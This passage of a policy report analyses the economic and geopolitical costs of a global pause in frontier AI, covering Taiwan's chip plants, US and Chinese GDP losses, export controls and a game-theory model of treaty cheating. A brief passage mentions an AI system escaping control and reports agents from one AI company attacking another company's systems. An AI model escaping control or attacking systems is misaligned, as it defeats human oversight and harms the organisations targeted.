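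TSMC's choice of which plants to cancel could matter more to Taiwan than the number it cancels. Suppose a pause led it to cancel nine of the 18 or 19 plants in development. If it spread the cuts evenly, it would build six or seven in Taiwan and about three overseas. If it kept every overseas plant, it would build only four in Taiwan. In the second case, Taiwan would have a permanently smaller share of the industry, even if orders recovered fully.

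A temporary fall in orders can produce a similar shift in shares of production, even if no capacity moves. If demand for the most advanced chips were 31% lower in 2030 and American plants stayed full, their share of production would rise from 15% to about 22%. That share would fall back once Taiwanese plants filled up again, so analysts should compare capacity as well as output.

TSMC might move production abroad even without a global AI pause, and that relocation would not be a cost of the pause. The company is considering a campus in Texas, but the plan depends on Congress extending a tax credit due to expire at the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*.

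### Whether a pause might make Taiwan safer

The AI race might give China a reason to attack Taiwan. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might blockade or destroy the chip plants supplying that rival, even if it also did itself great harm. A pause would make such an attack less urgent. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would help prevent geopolitical instability, citing concerns that advanced AI could undermine deterrence and encourage first strikes.

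This seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it applies to Taiwan. If China's leaders want Taiwan mainly because of history and national pride, they would still want it during a pause. If the pause had a fixed end date, the danger might return as both sides prepared to resume the race.

Inspections could give China another reason not to attack Taiwan. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new AI chips from the few places that make them, so Taiwanese plants would probably be central to the agreement. Attacking them would disrupt the checks that assure the United States and China that neither is secretly building better AI. That would deter China only if it valued the agreement.

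Inspections could also cause new disputes. Beijing might justify a blockade by accusing Taiwan of hiding chips, or Chinese inspectors might learn TSMC's trade secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Inspectors from countries acceptable to both sides could reduce that risk, but China might not trust results it could not check itself.

There is no reliable way to estimate how much these effects would change the probability of war, but it is possible to calculate how large a change would match the trade loss from a halt. If a war would cost Taiwan one year's GDP, leaving aside the deaths, each extra percentage point in the yearly probability of war would have an expected cost of 1% of GDP, so a rise of 2–4 points would equal the trade loss. If a war would cost five years' GDP, a rise of 0.4–0.8 points would be enough. A fall in the probability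 of the same size would cancel out the trade loss.

The effect on Taiwan's security could therefore be as large as its trade loss, and it could be a cost or a benefit. A cost is more likely if TSMC builds in America instead of Taiwan, and a benefit is more likely if fear of losing the AI race would otherwise push China towards war.

### How Taiwan could take part

Taiwan may be unable to sign a treaty that depends on its factories, because China would probably reject any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. But governments have found other ways to include Taiwan in international arrangements.

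| Form of participation | Existing example | Weakness for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Membership under another status | Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory and to the Pacific tuna commission as a "fishing entity" | China would have to accept it |
| Inspection without membership | International inspectors check Taiwan's nuclear sites | Taiwan would have no vote |
| A parallel agreement with Washington | The January and February 2026 trade and investment agreements | China might not trust checks that it had not negotiated |
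| Taiwan's own law | The planned controls on AI chip exports to China | Taiwan could repeal it |

The last three could work together. The American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which handle relations in place of embassies, signed the January agreement. The two governments used the same channel for February's tariff agreement, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said some of the planned export controls would match American ones because of commitments in that agreement.

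A pause could follow the same steps. The United States and China would sign the treaty, Taiwan would promise the United States that its factories would comply, and Taiwan's legislature would write the limits into law. International inspectors could then visit the factories without China having to recognise Taiwan.

Under this arrangement, the MIRI draft's limits on chip production would give Beijing, but not Taipei, a say over Taiwan's most important industry. Taiwan might reject that even if others covered its trade losses. The tuna commission is a better model for Taiwan because a fishing entity takes part in the commission's decisions as well as following its rules.

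## Estimate the loss to the United States

A halt to frontier training and research would probably cost the United States about 1.1–1.7% of GDP in its first year, or roughly $330–520 billion. Korea and Taiwan would each lose a larger share of GDP. Most of the US loss would come from unbuilt data centres and lower spending by shareholders.

### Why gross and net contributions differ

A $1 million server imported from Taiwan adds $1 million to American investment but nothing to American GDP, because GDP excludes imports. AI's net contribution to growth is its gross contribution, which counts all the investment, minus the imports.

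Estimates for 2025 varied widely, partly for this reason. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 92% of growth in the first half of the year, according to Gizmodo. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put AI's contribution to growth for the whole year at "basically zero". James Knightley of the bank ING estimates that technology investment, before subtracting imports, accounted for 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

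In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. They scale down the trade figures to avoid subtracting laptops that households buy. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters. TD Securities made its own estimate for one of those quarters, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*.

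| Percentage points of annualised growth | Gross | Imports | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025, Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, TD Securities | 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| First quarter of 2026, Soto and colleagues | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

TD's figure is negative because some of the imports went into something other than the investment, such as warehouses or products unrelated to AI. If statisticians could match every import to the investment it went into, the two would cancel out and leave zero, so the negative figure can't mean that buying servers made the economy smaller.

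The third quarter of 2026 shows the same problem on a larger scale. The economy grew at an annualised 4.3%, and business spending on equipment rose at a 21.8% rate, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Analysts at the Russian firm Eyler estimated for the newspaper Kommersant that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth. All business investment together added about 2.2 points, based on the breakdown in Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a market commentary. Even if all of that investment were for AI, AI's net contribution to growth would be only about 0.7 points. The figure could be higher if some of the imported equipment was still in storage, because statisticians count stored equipment as inventory.

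Quarterly estimates are also uncertain because the official figures change so much. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) shows that the agency, which compiles the national accounts, first put second-quarter growth at 1.5% and later at 2.2%. That 0.7-point revision is about as large as AI's net contribution to growth in the first quarter.

### Who loses when an American company cancels a data centre

A halt would reduce the amount invested in AI, so that amount is a better starting point for estimating the loss than AI investment's contribution to growth. The contribution measures how much investment is rising. If investment stopped rising, the contribution would drop to zero, but the economy would keep all the income it already had.

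Suppose American companies cancel $100 billion of data centres. On Bernstein's cost breakdown, about $43 billion of that would have bought AI chips, other processors and storage. If all of this equipment would have arrived inside imported servers, and a third of the other $57 billion would also have gone on imports, then imports fall by about $62 billion. The usual adjustment is to subtract that from the cancelled spending, which leaves an American loss of about $38 billion.

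That adjustment probably leaves out much of Nvidia's income. When Nvidia sells chips to a Taiwanese company that builds them into servers and ships the servers to Texas, the import price includes Nvidia's profit, so about $29 billion of the $62 billion is American income. The national accounts should record it as an American export, but not necessarily in the computer trade that Soto and colleagues subtract. Adding Nvidia's profit back raises the American loss to $67 billion and lowers the foreign loss to $33 billion.

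Korean memory makers would lose about $6 billion of the $33 billion and TSMC about $3 billion. The rest of the loss would fall on server assembly, networking and electrical gear, and other parts. Korea's loss could now be several times larger, because memory prices have risen sharply since Bernstein made its estimate. Lower prices would also reduce what Korea earned on the memory it kept selling, but buyers, including American ones, would save the same amount.

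History also suggests that the losses would spread unevenly abroad. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) uses data from 1993 to 2019 to study American investment booms that followed improvements in equipment. The booms raised GDP in Taiwan and Korea by more than those countries' overall trade with the United States would suggest. The effect was about as large in Mexico but modest in Canada.

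The nine largest technology companies will spend about $957 billion on AI in 2026. If three quarters of that is in the United States, American data-centre spending is about $720 billion a year. The table is based on the assumptions that this spending falls in proportion to chip orders and that GDP is $31 trillion.

| Design | Fall in orders | Spending cancelled, $ billion | American income lost, $ billion | Share of GDP |
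|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | 15% | 108 | 72 | 0.2% |
| Cap on the largest runs | 18% | 130 | 87 | 0.3% |
| Halt to training and research | 45% | 324 | 217 | 0.7% |

The estimated loss from a halt is close to the IMF's estimate for a slump. In the IMF's scenario, lower investment directly reduces American GDP by 0.8%, according to The Straits Times, and falling asset prices and tighter credit bring the total loss to 1.8%. The two estimates for the world differ for the same reason, since 0.4% is the direct loss and 1.1% is the total.

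The loss could be smaller if other industries used the workers and money that AI companies no longer needed. *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, published in The National Memo, reports that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025 and that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers. It also reports that many analysts blame AI borrowing for most of the past year's one-point rise in ten-year interest rates, though it doubts this explanation. If those analysts are right, a halt might help housebuilding, which high mortgage rates have hurt. These shifts would take time, and chip designers, who would have to change industries, would need much longer than electricians, who could move to other building projects.

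### Household wealth

Consumer spending in the United States grew at a 4.2% rate in the third quarter, while total wages rose only 0.6% over the past year after inflation. The Standard attributes most of the growth in spending to higher-income households whose shares had gained value.

A fall in share prices would reduce spending. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat in 2026. A fall of about 7% in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat.

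Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how much AI-related stock Americans own. As an example, assume they own $20 trillion of it and spend three cents less a year for every dollar they lose. If profits fell by 45% for five years and then recovered, the shares would lose about 14% of their value, as in the earlier example of a chip maker. Households would lose $2.8 trillion and spend $84 billion less a year, or 0.3% of GDP. If investors expected profits never to recover, households would lose $9 trillion and spend $270 billion less a year, or 0.9% of GDP.

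An analyst could replace the $20 trillion figure with households' total shareholdings, from the Federal Reserve's financial accounts, multiplied by AI companies' share of the stock market. The total should include the fall in spending but not the $2.8 trillion, because including that would count lost profits twice.

### Revenue abroad, tax and productivity

American chip designers would also lose profits on data centres in other countries. If a quarter of the $957 billion is spent abroad and that spending fell by 45%, Nvidia would lose about $31 billion of gross profit, or 0.1% of American GDP.

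Laboratories and cloud companies would lose much less at first. They could keep selling existing models, and most foreign customers outside China would have few other suppliers. Suppose they earn $100 billion a year abroad from AI, and a pause reduces the growth of that income from 50% to 25% a year (all three figures are assumed). The loss is $25 billion in the first year but reaches about $450 billion in the fifth, or 1.5% of today's US GDP. Export losses could become the largest part of the total US loss if a pause lasted long enough.

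Federal tax receipts might hardly change in the first year of a halt. Assuming the government would have collected 17% of the $217 billion in lost income, it would lose about $37 billion. But American companies can deduct most equipment from their taxable profits in the year they install it, so a company that cancels its servers pays more tax at first. If 60% of the cancelled $324 billion is equipment, companies would pay about $41 billion more at the 21% corporate tax rate. Receipts would still fall if share prices fell, because investors would pay less capital-gains tax. Even so, the US government has less budgetary reason than South Korea's to refuse a pause.

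Productivity is the hardest part to estimate. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). The OECD projects gains of up to 1.3 percentage points a year for the most exposed large economies. If half the gains need new models, a five-year halt would leave GDP between 0.2% and 3.3% lower at the end than it would otherwise have been. CFR also cites an Anthropic estimate that models already available in late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. If that is right, businesses could still get plenty of growth from existing models during a pause.

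### What the leader gives up and what it risks

The United States has the most capable AI, so it has the most to gain from staying ahead. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that control of AI brings strategic advantages, such as better cyber defences and autonomous weapons. They expect authoritarian states to break any agreement and use the pause to catch up with or overtake the United States.

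An invented example shows why a leader might reject a pause that its rival would accept.

| Outcome | Chance if the race continues | Chance with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wins the race | 60% | 50% |
| China wins the race | 30% | 45% |
| A disaster harms both | 10% | 5% |

Suppose each country assigns a value of zero to losing to its rival. The pause lowers the United States' chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance of disaster by five, so the United States gains only if a disaster would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good. China gains either way. This result depends on the assumption that a pause would help China catch up, which may be wrong. If a pause instead preserved the American lead, both countries could gain.

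As the leader in AI, the United States arguably also has the most to lose from an accident. American companies train most of the strongest models, mainly in American data centres, so an AI system that escaped control would probably start on American networks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face this summer came from OpenAI, and both companies are American. A cyberattack could also do more damage in a rich economy that depends heavily on connected devices. And if a rival feared that the United States was about to win the AI race, American laboratories and data centres would be obvious targets for sabotage.

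These risks could outweigh the economic loss. Five years of losses at the first-year rate would total 5–9% of one year's GDP, leaving aside productivity and the growing loss of exports. If a pause made a disaster costing ten years' GDP one percentage point less likely, its expected benefit would be 10% of one year's GDP, slightly more than that total.

### The position in Washington

President Trump opposes limits on AI at home and abroad. On 14 September he responded to calls for a slowdown by writing that strong regulation would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence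 ban* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but also said "we have to be careful", Voice of America reported.

In January, Congress may become more favourable to a pause. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After the election, the Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari called for her party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

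She supports a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and stop the training of models that use 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. That limit is ten times the one in the two treaty drafts. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the old Congress. In the new Congress, even if every Democrat voted for the bill, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

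Narrower measures are more likely to pass. The Frontier Act, which began with sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". House leaders from both parties also support stricter limits on chip sales to China, so Congress may find it easier to restrict China's AI than America's.

The public favours some restrictions, perhaps because most voters own few AI shares but may live near a data centre or pay higher electricity bills. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the companies with the most to lose have unusual access to the White House. When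 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Trump lobbied the board to bring him back.

A negotiator should distinguish between the United States stopping alone and stopping together with China, which American politicians often conflate. The Sanders bill would stop American laboratories whatever China did, so they could lose foreign customers to rivals that kept improving. That would not happen if all laboratories stopped. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" is an argument against stopping alone, and it is much weaker if China stops too.

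Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" seems to rule out even a mutual limit. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which would be a narrow mutual limit. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement, and it would cost American AI companies almost nothing, so it is weak evidence that Trump would accept a pause.

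McBride and Thierer also oppose mutual limits, mainly because they expect other countries to cheat. They think reliable checks would require access to models and data that governments and companies would refuse to give. Inspectors who counted chips and monitored data centres, as in the MIRI draft, would need less of that access. An American official who shares McBride and Thierer's view might therefore accept a limit on compute but reject one on what models can do.

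## Weigh China's costs and whether a freeze would fix the American lead

American opponents of a pause expect China to use it to catch up. The Chinese newspaper Global Times has described a proposed slowdown as a way to hold China back. The same agreement couldn't do both, so which view is right could depend on the terms.

A halt to frontier training and research would probably cost China about 0.3–0.55% of GDP in the first year, compared with about 0.8% for the United States. Neither figure counts lower share prices or slower productivity growth. Beijing's decision probably depends more on whether a pause would leave China behind the United States for good.

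### Income from AI investment and exports

China's AI spending is hard to measure because so much of it is public. Private investors put only about $10 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, but according to CFR the government spent an estimated $900 billion over the past decade on AI, quantum technology and biotech, or about $90 billion a year. Both figures probably leave out most of what large Chinese technology companies spend on their own data centres.

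If half of the government money went to AI, public and private investment together would be about $55 billion a year. Company data centres might bring the total to $100–200 billion (an assumed range). If a halt cut this spending by 45%, the same share by which world chip orders fall in the earlier estimate, China would spend $45–90 billion less a year, or 0.2–0.45% of its roughly $20 trillion GDP. China's income would fall by less than that, because some of the money would have gone on imported chips.

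Chinese exporters would also lose sales to American data centres. In the earlier estimate, a halt cancels $324 billion of American spending, which costs foreign suppliers about $107 billion. Excluding the losses of Korean memory makers and TSMC, about $78 billion of that falls on suppliers of server assembly, networking, electrical gear and other parts. If China supplies a quarter of this (also an assumption), it loses about $19 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. It would lose most of that even if it refused to join the pause, as long as the United States stopped buying.

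China's chip designers and factories are much more exposed than the economy as a whole. American export controls give them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. During a halt, Chinese laboratories could switch their research chips to serving users and order fewer new ones. Orders might fall less than in America, because China is short of chips and so probably has more unmet demand for inference. But Beijing cares about this industry for more than its income. CFR reports that the latest five-year plan increases investment in AI-related technologies as part of a drive for self-reliance.

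### Spreading existing AI through the economy

China's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through industry and services, and a pause would not affect most of that work. CFR treats adoption as fairly independent of development. It cites Microsoft's estimates of how many people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the highest. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, so power is less likely to limit how much AI its businesses can run.

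The programme would still lose the gains from better models. If the earlier estimate for the world also holds for China, a five-year halt would leave Chinese GDP about 1.25% lower by its end. This would especially concern China's government, which is counting on productivity to offset a shrinking workforce. The loss would be smaller if laboratories used the chips freed by the halt to serve more businesses.

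A pause could also leave Chinese companies with weaker models than their American rivals, if each country kept only what it had already trained. The economic cost looks small. On the same assumptions, new models add a quarter of a percentage point a year, so being stuck six months behind would cost about 0.1% of GDP. The Associated Press also reported in the Los Angeles Times that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. The gap could matter far more for cyberattacks and weapons, where a slightly better model might defeat a slightly worse one.

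### Measuring the cost against a restricted path

American export controls already slow China's frontier AI labs, so a forecast that ignores them would overstate how much China would lose from a pause. Washington changed the controls twice in 2026, in opposite directions.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and for equivalent or weaker chips. A company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of what it shipped for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. Buyers also had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

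The bureau restricted rented computing with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which let them train models on hardware they couldn't import. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as a single data centre towards that limit.

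The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A licence is also required when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

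Separately, suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* lists exemptions for qualifying shipments to American-owned companies in those five countries and for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

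The rule could remove a large part of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that chips accessed remotely would make up nearly a third of China's AI chip stock by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times. The institute expected South-East Asia to host 72% of China's overseas AI compute, or nearly a quarter of the whole stock.

Training would suffer more than inference, because a large training run needs many linked chips. A company can serve users from scattered clusters below the threshold. The threshold is still much looser than the limit of 10^24 operations in both treaty drafts. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 750 H100s could perform that many operations in about 16 days.

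Suppose that without the November rule China would have 100 units of computing at the end of 2027, with 32 of them rented abroad, and would use 50 for frontier training and research. A halt would then take away all 50 frontier units. Suppose also that laboratories respond to the rule by cutting frontier work first. If the rule removes all the rented units, 18 frontier units remain for a halt to take away. If licences and evasion save half of the rented units, 34 remain. A halt would therefore take between about a third and two thirds as much computing from China's frontier programme as a forecast without the rule implies. China's income would change much less, because the rent it paid to a Malaysian data centre was not Chinese income.

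Nobody knows how long the restrictions will last. House leaders want tighter limits, while Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). An analyst should estimate what China would lose from a pause with and without such sales. If China expects to buy Blackwells in 2029, it would lose two or three years of training on much better chips in a five-year pause that began now.

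### What Beijing has said about slowing down

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, China's government first responded to the calls for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" of AI. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a mutual pause.

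The state-run Global Times had been harsher the day before. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to the Los Angeles Times. The charge had some basis, since Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. But the editorial was attacking a slowdown combined with chip controls, so it leaves open how the newspaper would treat a pause on equal terms, and it is not a statement of China's negotiating position.

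Other Chinese statements sound more open to limits. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. After Xi and Trump met in November, the Chinese government said both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. These statements, like the new US–China dialogue on AI, are compatible with a pause but don't commit China to one.

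China responded much more directly to the November chip rule. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has a strong one available because it dominates the supply of critical minerals that chip makers need. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November.

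Chinese scholars have also commented on the chip dispute, though not about a pause. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the November summit would not alter America's fundamental choice to compete strategically with China. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the new rule to domestic political pressure and rivalry between departments. If officials in Beijing agree with Zhu, they may see a pause as another way for Washington to compete. If they agree with Chen, they may doubt that any American promise would outlast the next dispute in Washington.

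Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described the obstacle more precisely when she asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. A negotiator could reverse the question and ask Beijing which limits it would accept if Washington suspended the November rule.

### Would a freeze lock in the American lead?

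A freeze could let American companies keep the best models, most of the known computing power for AI and nearly all of the business market outside China. CFR points out that countries now start with American platforms and tools when they adopt AI, which reinforces the American position. Those customers might become even harder to win if nobody could release a better model for five years.

The market advantage is the least certain of these. If quality stopped improving, customers would probably pay more attention to price, and Chinese models are often cheaper. Anyone can also run Chinese open-weight models without paying a laboratory. A pause might therefore help Chinese companies sell AI in poorer countries, if they had enough chips to serve customers there.

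If the American lead in AI would otherwise grow every year, China would be better off freezing it now. American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, and Washington may tighten its controls further. AI systems are also doing more of the work of AI research, so the country with the best models may advance faster and faster. During a pause, China could put AI into its factories and offices while American laboratories were unable to move further ahead.

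However, the gap might shrink without a pause. According to CFR, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, compared with 32% for American ones. If the past decade's trend continues, the ratio will be two to one by 2028. China also accounts for nearly 70% of recent AI patents, although CFR warns that volume doesn't equal impact. A Chinese official who trusted these trends more than the spending figures would see a freeze as a sacrifice.

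The two trends give China and the United States reasons to prefer different pause terms. A cap on training compute would limit the resource the United States has most of, while leaving China's researchers free to look for better algorithms. A ban on frontier research would also stop that search. So China might accept a cap but reject a ban, even though either would cost it little income. American negotiators would probably have the opposite preference.

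### The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement that treats leaders and followers differently. It recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members gave up the right to build one. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, was one of the favoured five, but it still denounced the treaty as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992.

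A pause that left existing models in use would be unequal in a similar way. China already has strong models and would keep them, so its position would be closer to that of a nuclear power with a smaller arsenal than to that of a country without nuclear weapons. Countries with no frontier laboratory would give up the option of building frontier models. The MIRI draft would give China the same formal power as the United States on its governing council. Miotti's draft would remove much of the inequality by banning existing models above the cap in every country, but it would cost American companies much more.

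The treaty's history gives a follower two reasons to be careful. More than fifty years later, all five recognised nuclear states still have nuclear weapons, so a leader's promise to share or give up its advantage later may be worth little. The treaty was also originally set to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. China might suspect that a five-year AI pause would also be extended indefinitely.

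The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows how unequal terms can fail. Most countries accepted them, but India and Pakistan refused to join and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. These countries had strong security reasons for wanting the weapon. China would have similar reasons to leave an AI pause if it believed that American models gave the United States a military advantage.

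The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on what the follower can do during the freeze. A country with last year's AI model can use it to run factories, write software and treat patients, and most of AI's economic value may come from this kind of use. Nuclear weapons offer no equivalent, because a country without a bomb gets no security from its rivals' bombs.

### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

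In a November paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) of Texas A&M University models how fast a follower country could catch up with a leader in AI. On the paper's capability scale, zero is a model that automates machine-learning engineering, and one is a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader and follower are generic, and Gan's figures are not estimates for the United States and China.

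The main equation gives the follower's speed of progress at time t:

dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γ_B t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The term before the plus sign is the follower's own research. a_B sets its initial speed, which rises as research capacity grows at the rate γ_B and as better models make research more productive, an effect measured by φ. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month, about 10.6% in Gan's example, and stops if the follower catches up.

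Suppose the gap is 100 points when the leader halts. In the first month, diffusion closes about 10.6 points and the follower's own research about 2.4, so diffusion supplies 81% of the progress. Once the gap is 50 points, diffusion closes only 5.3 points a month. The follower therefore slows as it catches up, and it needs 12 months to reach a leader that was six months ahead when it halted.

Gan inferred the 81% rather than measuring how much any country learns from its rival. It is the amount of diffusion that would reconcile the six-month lag with the 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Citing the 81% as evidence that China depends on American research would therefore be circular. In a simpler version of the model, the same 12 months would imply 94% diffusion with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

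How much China learns from American models is disputed. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from models such as Claude, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If American laboratories prevented half of the diffusion in Gan's example, the catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months.

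American opponents of a pause fear that the United States would lose its lead, which would happen within a year if it halted alone. If China also halted and both complied, the gap would stay the size it was when the freeze began, which the Global Times might fear. On Gan's full-speed path, progress accelerates so much that the second half of the scale takes only about three months. A country that stayed six months behind would trail by about 6% of the scale at the start and about 70% at the end. If AI progress does speed up like this, China would be much better off with an early pause than a late one.

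### Why cooperation lasts 18.9 months in the model

A mutual pause becomes harder to sustain over time, even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that broke the agreement later would have more chips. The time it would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader would have that long to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

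Gan then assigns each country a value for each outcome.

| Outcome for a country | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply with the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it gets away with it and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time and starts racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping the chance that high takes more inspection, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from complying instead of racing, so it will pay no more than that for inspections. At Gan's assumed cost, that buys enough inspection only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9, after which the model no longer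 supports voluntary cooperation.

Other assumptions move the date a great deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
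| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower's own research is 42% as fast as the leader's, instead of 13% | 2.5 |

The last row may matter most for China. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Research at 42% of the leader's pace would need about 18% of the leader's compute. All other countries combined have at most about a third as much computing power in known clusters as the United States, and China would need a little over half of that combined total to reach 18%. If it has that much, the model implies that cooperation would break down within months unless monitoring were cheaper or the other assumptions changed.

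No evidence supports the values in the model, as Gan acknowledges for the two that matter most, the value of surviving and the value of strategic control. They also imply milder risks than the rest of the paper, which gives a full-speed takeoff a 75% chance of catastrophe. With the risks from that scenario, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach by restarting, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, cooperation ends almost immediately at the assumed monitoring cost.

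In the model, being overtaken is also a decisive loss. But in Gan's example, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the top of the scale first, because its research is so much faster. An American official who cared only about finishing first would therefore worry less about cheating than the model implies, while one who feared what China could do with a temporary lead would worry as much or more.

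The 18.9 months is best read as an example of how a pause can weaken with time, not a forecast of how long an American–Chinese agreement would last. But the mechanism is plausible, and a five-year pause would need terms that slow the weakening, such as limits on new chips or increasingly frequent inspections.

### Pause terms that could change China's answer

Several terms would change China's position much more than its income.

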